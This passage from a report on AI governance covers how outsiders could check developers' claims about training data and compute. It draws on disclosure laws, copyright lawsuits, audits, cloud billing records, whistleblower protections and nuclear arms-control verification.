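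OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives one description of the data for the model and all its later releases, so an outsider has trouble telling which data went into which release.

The Californian disclosures are no easier to test. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines a document in which Anthropic says its datasets contain "billions of tokens" and "may include" aggregate consumer information. Johnston thinks "billions" is far too low, since Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. That is very likely right, but the statement is not strictly false, because 15 trillion is 15,000 billion. The statement about consumer information would be true whatever the data contained. Johnston finds the disclosures from OpenAI and xAI similarly vague, and considers Anthropic's perhaps the best of the three.

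Regulators may not find false statements either. The European Commission says that its AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the form properly, but not whether they trained on particular works. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted those that had published no summary. This may lead providers to fill in the form more completely, but their answers could still be false.

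*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules to nutrition labels and argues that lawmakers have made too little use of research on effective disclosure. The simplest improvement for verification would be to require developers to publish a Merkle root of the data with each summary. The public would learn nothing more at first, but a regulator or court that later obtained the data could check whether the developer had changed it since.

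### What lawsuits have revealed

American courts can order companies to hand over evidence before a trial, so copyright lawsuits have become the closest thing to a compulsory audit of training data. The most revealing so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by authors. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen and at least two million from another, PiLiMi. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. It later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

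Johnston points out that Anthropic's Californian disclosure does not mention the pirate libraries and appears to leave out the scanned books too. An outsider was able to find this gap in the summary, but only because of a lawsuit. The gap does not prove the disclosure false, because the ruling is clearer about what Anthropic downloaded and kept than about which books went into each released model. Anthropic has agreed to destroy the pirated files, which will make it harder to establish later which books each model was trained on.

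In lawsuits, developers usually let the other side inspect training data only under strict conditions. In another case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to show its data at its San Francisco office on a computer without an internet connection. The inspectors could not bring in phones or cameras, or copy the data into their notes.

In the case brought by *The New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI provided two virtual machines, and the newspapers' experts and lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching them. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results stored on one machine. They recovered much of the material but not its folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not use it to trace where their articles had gone. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. The Times's owner reported spending $10.8 million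 on AI litigation in 2024.

Inspectors see only the data the developer hands over, but hiding data from a court is much riskier than giving vague answers on a public form. Courts can also compare the data with internal emails and testimony. But they act only when someone sues, often years after training, and confidentiality orders keep the public from seeing much of what inspectors find.

### Models whose data anyone can inspect

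A few developers release the training code, the checkpoints, and either the data or the means to rebuild it. Banaei and colleagues could repeat part of OLMo 2's training because the Allen Institute for AI had released these materials. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, is similarly open. Its developers say they removed pages from websites that had since opted out of AI crawling. Anyone can rebuild the dataset and look for pages the developers missed.

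Open data also makes compute claims easier to check. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers report about 15 trillion training tokens. An outsider can count the tokens and calculate

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The release lets outsiders re-run parts of the training without asking permission, but it does not prove that the developers used no other data. Repeating even the whole run would cost only about $9 million, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

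Publishing a dataset also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a Stanford investigation that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. A closed developer with the same images in its data would have had to find them itself.

Frontier developers have strong reasons not to publish their training data. Rivals could copy their choice of data, and developers may have no right to publish licensed text or users' conversations. Orr adds that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to keep their data secret. At the rate Anthropic paid per book, a list that revealed 100,000 pirated books could lead to a claim of about $300 million. A Merkle root would protect trade secrets and private data, but it would also preserve evidence for future lawsuits, so developers are unlikely to publish one unless the law requires it.

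## Auditors, cloud companies, whistleblowers and legal powers

The writers who sued Anthropic learned about its libraries of pirated books because a court could make the company hand over its records. No test of a finished model could have shown where the books came from. People with the right access can read internal emails, ask an engineer what a job was for, or compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. But they can be misled, and most need either the developer's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary.

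### Audited disclosures of compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board said verifiers could check, now or soon, the amount of compute and its division between training and inference. It listed audits by people as one of four ways to do so. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project describe how such an audit might work. They want AI companies to publish regular "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company that promised to use less compute to make its models more capable could then show its rivals that it had done so.

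The company would first log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other entries would depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, which AI agent started it, and which jobs and agents it started |
| Answering customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, the text, and whether the company later trains on it |
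| Internal use of models | The same, with the staff member's account and any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the tokens, the text, and which workloads it monitors |

The log would leave out the text of conversations where the company has promised the customer not to keep it. An auditor could count the tokens in those conversations but couldn't see what they were used for.

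Next, the company would convert all its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, data preparation, training, and any internal use of models that supports this work.

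They illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 19% | 51% |
| Answers to customers that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

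Dean and Larsen describe the second row as part of the first, but their figures add up to 100% only if the two rows are separate. If they are separate, capabilities work takes 66% of the company's compute before the slowdown and 20% after it.

In the third step, the company would publish the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute went to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

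Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides this job into checking that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and checking that the company has no other compute. The logs help only with the first check. For the second, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company, such as chip registries or cloud companies' records.

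### How far such an audit could be wrong

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, so it deserves much less weight than a measured error rate.

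Even if the 6% figure is right, it is a lot of compute at a large company. If it means 6% of the total, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them. In four months, those chips could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the American state laws. The audit would therefore work much better for a limit on a company's overall research effort than for a ban on training runs above a certain size.

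An error of six percentage points might even be too large for some limits on research. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the measured share were 15%, the real share could be 21%. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

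Dean and Larsen worry most about two weaknesses. A company could benefit from compute that its own logs don't cover, or it could put capabilities research in the wrong category. Neither requires an outright lie, since "capabilities" has no sharp definition and staff can persuade themselves that a borderline project belongs in the convenient category. They would have companies explicitly deny doing either, which would make it harder to offer excuses later. Executives could also lie, or employees could hide work from the executives.

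For these reasons, they want the disclosure to appear in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial filings or a dedicated law as soon as possible. A chief executive who could be personally liable would have a strong reason to check the numbers before signing them. That seems plausible, and that check might improve the figures more than the outside audit does.

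### METR at Anthropic

Outside reviewers have already obtained some of the internal data that such an auditor would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, is the most experienced of these reviewers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

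METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

METR got much more direct access to evidence later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that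 Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

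METR also used figures for training compute in its assessment, and confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It worked from Anthropic's records and from interviews, so this conclusion depends on the records being accurate. An outside reviewer with this access can catch a company whose public statements don't match its private data. The reviewer would need a second source, such as electricity bills or invoices for rented chips, to detect false private data.

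METR found a mismatch between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would have taken it to mean a lower number.

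METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This finding required a reviewer who could read both versions of the report, and could not have come from a power meter or network tap.

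The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

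That arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary review, and better than concealing the gaps in a report. But readers cannot tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A committee could have a second team examine it in private, which would test METR's judgement without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

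### What financial audit can teach

METR avoids a conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers, but it still depends on them for access, which it might lose if it upset them. Financial auditors are paid by the companies they examine, but they have legal duties that those companies cannot negotiate away.

Much of that law was passed after auditing failures. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that its auditor should have challenged. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from designing a client's accounting systems and then auditing them. The act also set up a board to inspect auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison terms for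 those who knowingly certify false ones.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need similar rules. Desai heads a firm that sells such audits and would probably benefit from strict accreditation, but the argument is sound. If a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them, it is judging its own work. And if the developer narrows the audit's scope enough, an accurate, favourable report can still mislead customers, who may take it as approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain what they left out and submit to independent quality reviews.

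Auditors also have to get evidence from someone other than the company they are auditing. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not ask a bank in Singapore directly about money supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An auditor that checks a developer's claimed GPU-hours only against the developer's own logs would make the same mistake.

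Some organisations are trying to set standards before the law requires them. AVERI, a nonprofit, started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper that began the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out its founding framework, which defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. This arrangement solves part of the secrecy problem when evaluating a finished model, but checking a compute figure would also require access to training records.

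### Cloud companies as witnesses

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can provide independent evidence of their use, as a bank does in a financial audit. Its billing records show what hardware it supplied and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic without reading the customer's files, which often shows whether the work was training or inference.

An auditor can use a cloud bill to do a simple check on a compute claim. Renting 20,000 H100s for 90 days provides 43.2 million GPU-hours, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer declared only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips would have averaged 13% utilisation, and the auditor should ask what else they were used for. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed experiments or idle time, but the developer would have to give one that fits the logs.

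Unlike most other records of compute, the bill also appears in two companies' accounts, as a cost for the developer and as revenue for the cloud company. Both companies would have to alter their books to falsify it convincingly, and at least one of them usually has shareholders and a financial auditor.

A developer can make the check harder by splitting work across several suppliers. If four cloud companies each host a quarter of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, each sees only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. Someone has to collect all four sets of records and work out that the customers are connected, and front companies can hide that connection. A 2023 executive order called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

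Cloud companies can reveal much less about a developer's data than about its compute. They may know that a customer stored 60 terabytes, but customers generally encrypt their files and contracts forbid the cloud company from reading them. A regulator who wanted to know whether those files included pirated books would have to ask the developer.

The larger problem is that cloud companies often have a financial interest in the developers they would be reporting on. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent it chips. Microsoft has a similar double role at OpenAI. If a regulator restricted one of these developers, its cloud supplier could lose a major customer, and the supplier's investment in the developer could fall in value. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, there is no independent supplier, and the only billing records are Google's own.

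A witness with a stake in the outcome can still be useful, but only if the law requires it to report and punishes it for lying, as the law does with banks that report on profitable customers. A voluntary statement from a developer's largest shareholder would add little. Legally requiring cloud companies to keep usage records for several years and to answer auditors directly would help considerably, and it would cost them little because they already keep most of this information for billing.

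### What regulators can demand

Laws can replace the developer's permission, but most of the current ones give an authority documents to read, not the means to test what they say. The main powers and pledges stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law or pledge | Status | Can anyone test a compute or data figure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement began in August 2026 | The AI Office can request the figures and has some power to test them |
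| California's SB 53 | In force | No routine test, though a lawsuit could force out evidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No routine test, unless the state makes further rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in January 2028 | A private auditor could, if its scope includes the figure |
| White House Accord | Companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors | Only if a company asks its auditor to |
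| Bills before the US Congress | Not law | Possibly, through evaluators inside the companies |

Europe has the strongest powers already in force. The AI Office can require documents covering the developer's compute and training data. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Its experts could count a model's parameters if they had the weights, but they would still need the training records to check the number of training tokens.

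The office has begun cautiously, with requests for information, so its legal power to test a figure is considerably greater than its present practice.

California mostly receives safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. SB 53 does not require developers to report a compute figure, so officials have none to check. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit would let the state demand internal records, but the state would first need some reason to suspect a violation. New York's law sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining banks. How much that office checks will depend largely on the rules it makes.

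Illinois comes closest to the model used in financial auditing. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire independent auditors to check their compliance and publish summaries of the results. But a company can comply fully with a safety framework that contains no compute figures, so the auditors may never check any.

The White House Accord has the earliest deadline but no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their safety controls and aim to have an independent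 board committee meet to review compliance. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

Under the Accord, auditors assess those controls, which need not involve compute or data. Desai points out that the text has no criteria for who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independent. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a demanding reviewer with wide access or a former consultant for a week.

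Congress might go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the final text lets them see training records, those evaluators would be in the best position to test a compute claim, because they could compare a company's report with the work going on around them.

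### Whistleblowers and interviews

Auditors and regulators examine what they know to ask for, but an employee can tell them about a training run that appears in no log, or about an instruction to classify a run as something else. A large run needs many people to prepare data, schedule jobs and repair faults, so a dishonest company would have to rely on many people's silence.

If 50 people knew about a hidden training run and each had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 5% would raise the total to 92%. If only five people knew, the total would be 23% even with that protection. These chances are not really independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but the example shows why a hidden run is much less likely to be reported when few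 people know about it. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may need to know about a run.

Employees have good reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Employees of a secret government project would face much greater risks.

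California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may know more about the company's real compute use than anyone, yet could fall outside this protection. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law, but that helps little if a false compute figure appeared in a press release that no AI law covers. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to reports of breaches of the act.

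Besides the protection that financial law offers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. If developers published their compute in financial filings, as Dean and Larsen hope, an employee who exposed a materially false figure might qualify for a payment.

Auditors can also interview employees instead of waiting for them to come forward. Choosing employees at random works badly in a large company. If 20 of 2,000 employees know about a hidden run, 15 random interviews have only a 14% chance of including one of them. Interviewing the small group that runs the cluster works much better. If that group has 40 members and 10 of them know, 15 interviews will almost certainly include at least one who knows.

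That person may still lie, so the most useful questions are ones whose answers the auditor can check. If an engineer says that a group of chips was under repair for three weeks in June, the auditor can compare that with the repair tickets, the power readings and the cloud company's bill.

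## Lessons from arms control, and treaty designs that combine the checks

A regulator can fine a company for a false answer, but rival states have to agree on the checks in advance, because no court can order the United States or China to open its data centres to the other. Rival states have made such agreements before, mostly for nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

### Counting nuclear material

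The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian sites to make them. Ansari lists its methods as material accounting, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images.

The accounting starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets a detection time for each material, the period within which it aims to notice that a significant quantity is missing. This is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn the last two into a weapon.

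The operator keeps the books, and inspectors measure the stock to test them:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens in storage areas. The agency needs these because measurements are imprecise. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft.

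Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. An AI agreement could also define its own significant quantity. About 24,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months, so inspectors would want to detect that many missing chips in much less than four months.

However, a chip in its declared rack may be training a banned model, whereas plutonium in a sealed container is not in use. Computation also leaves no residue like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can pick up on a cloth years later. After training a model, a state can copy the weights onto a few drives and use the same chips again, while building a bomb uses up the plutonium.

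### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only ones that needed intrusive checks.

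Neither number came from a calculation. If a year produced 50 unexplained tremors, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but both governments were still deciding how much doubt they could accept. States would have to make the same decision about AI. The earlier chip-inspection calculation gave about 1,250 inspections a month for one training limit and 12,500 for another, and negotiators would probably argue over every factor in the formula.

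Seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could detect a suspicious event from outside. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so the verifier depends more on access, which also gives it opportunities to spy. Daley warns that AI makes this worse, because better analysis of the same records reveals more secrets as well as more cheating.

### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. But a Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived near the factory and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These checks continued until 2001.

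Inspectors could also tell SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart in the field without opening them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that measured the neutrons coming from a missile. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed.

An inspector at the gate of a chip-packaging plant could count chips in the same way, and a network tap measures the data entering or leaving a data centre. But the 2026 paper argues that no physical measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are too immature to settle a dispute. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it matters less for one that limits compute, because chips, power and network traffic can all be measured.

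The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and Russia denied it. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. Years of meetings failed to resolve the dispute.

### Declare everything, then check a sample

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with an identifying number for each. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers to hide their design.

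Checks on AI training use the same logic as New START when a developer commits to a transcript before the verifier picks segments to re-run. But New START covered hundreds of large objects, and satellites could see many of their launchers. An AI agreement would have to cover millions of small objects, and an operator can switch a data centre from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software.

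New START's methods worked, but they could not keep the treaty in force. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

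In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which does not commit any of them to a numerical limit.

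### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each one was real without learning how to build it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this with neutrons. Before the test, the warhead's owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring the total to about 1,000. For example, if a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 700 counts. A fake would produce a different pattern of totals.

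The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares several sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the warhead under test and which on one known to be genuine, perhaps taken from a deployed missile. A set preloaded for a fake would give the wrong result on the genuine warhead.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training, like warhead checks that hide the weapon's design, aim to confirm a claim without revealing secrets. They also face similar difficulties. Researchers have worked on warhead checks for decades, but no arms-control treaty has yet relied on one that measures a warhead while hiding its design. Warheads are easier to check than AI models in one respect, because inspectors can compare them with a genuine example. There is no agreed example of a safe AI model, and developers release new models every few months.

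### Where inspection failed

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. The agency found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex they had visited regularly. They had checked what Iraq declared and had no practical way to look for anything it hadn't declared. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access, including to undeclared places, in countries that accept it.

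An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other checks as smaller clusters become dangerous.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same chips can run a chatbot or train a new model. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets and still miss violations.

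Chemical weapons overlap with civilian industry in a similar way, but states still agreed to inspections. The treaty sorts chemicals into schedules by risk and allows "challenge inspections", in which one member can demand a search of a suspicious site in another. Ansari considers both useful models for AI. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, which suggests that states can have such a right and still find it too politically damaging to use.

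### How far the analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main argument for the analogy is that frontier AI needs scarce, specialised hardware from a few factories, as bombs need scarce material. Mauricio Baker, quoted by Ansari, argued in 2023 that with some preparation the problems of AI verification could be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". The history also suggests that technical work can widen the political options. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) credits new ways of checking missiles with helping to make the INF Treaty possible.

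Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, not one type of weapon. Companies do most of the development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Stolen knowledge is another problem. Soviet spies got secrets out of even the Manhattan Project, and it is easier to carry a model's weights than to use a bomb design.

Daley raises what may be the most serious objection. Cold War treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not win a nuclear war. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country might have no similar reason to stop. Hatz describes a related argument about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, whereas the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded once the two superpowers were vulnerable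 to each other.

The analogy is therefore fairly good for counting hardware and designing inspections, weaker for checking what the hardware did, and weakest for predicting whether states will want an agreement. Hatz adds that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods will not work for AI.

### When an alarm may be a fault

In 2003, Japan acknowledged that the records of its Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 25 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Officials explained that some of it had gone into waste, some had decayed, and earlier estimates of how much the fuel contained had been too high. They later reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the remaining gap was enough for about seven bombs, and the same discrepancy in a hostile country could have caused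 a crisis.

AI monitoring would produce many such puzzles. Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres every month, and 1% of the checks on honest sites raise an alarm. That gives about 24 false alarms a year. If one site cheats once in that year and the check has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 28 will be real. If a country treated every alarm as a violation, the agreement would collapse within a month or two.

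The parties therefore need an agreed procedure like the one Cankaya wants for failed recomputations. For example, the operator might have three days to explain a mismatch and hand over the logs. If that did not resolve the mismatch, a neutral team could re-run the disputed work within two weeks, and inspectors could visit the site within a month. A joint commission would then record the case as a fault, a violation or unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that stalling would not help a cheater.

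The commission should also look for patterns, because a year's alarms can be suspicious together even if no single one proves anything. If honest sites produce an average of 24 unexplained alarms a year, 40 or more in one year would happen by chance less than once in 500 years.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disagreements. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's AI computing capacity if the agreement collapsed. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know what the signal means. The equivalent signal for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree. A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement would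 be better than none. That may be true, but governments are unlikely to give a rival this much power over their economies without knowing what would happen between the first suspected violation and the destruction of their computing capacity.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly objects to supporters calling Plan A's verification "trustless". The parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes.

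### How soon the alarm has to come

Detection is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts development. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay when

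3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32%.

A 32% chance of timely detection may be enough to deter a calculating government, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries would pay for at most 1.7 times as much monitoring, which would raise the chance of timely detection to 49%.

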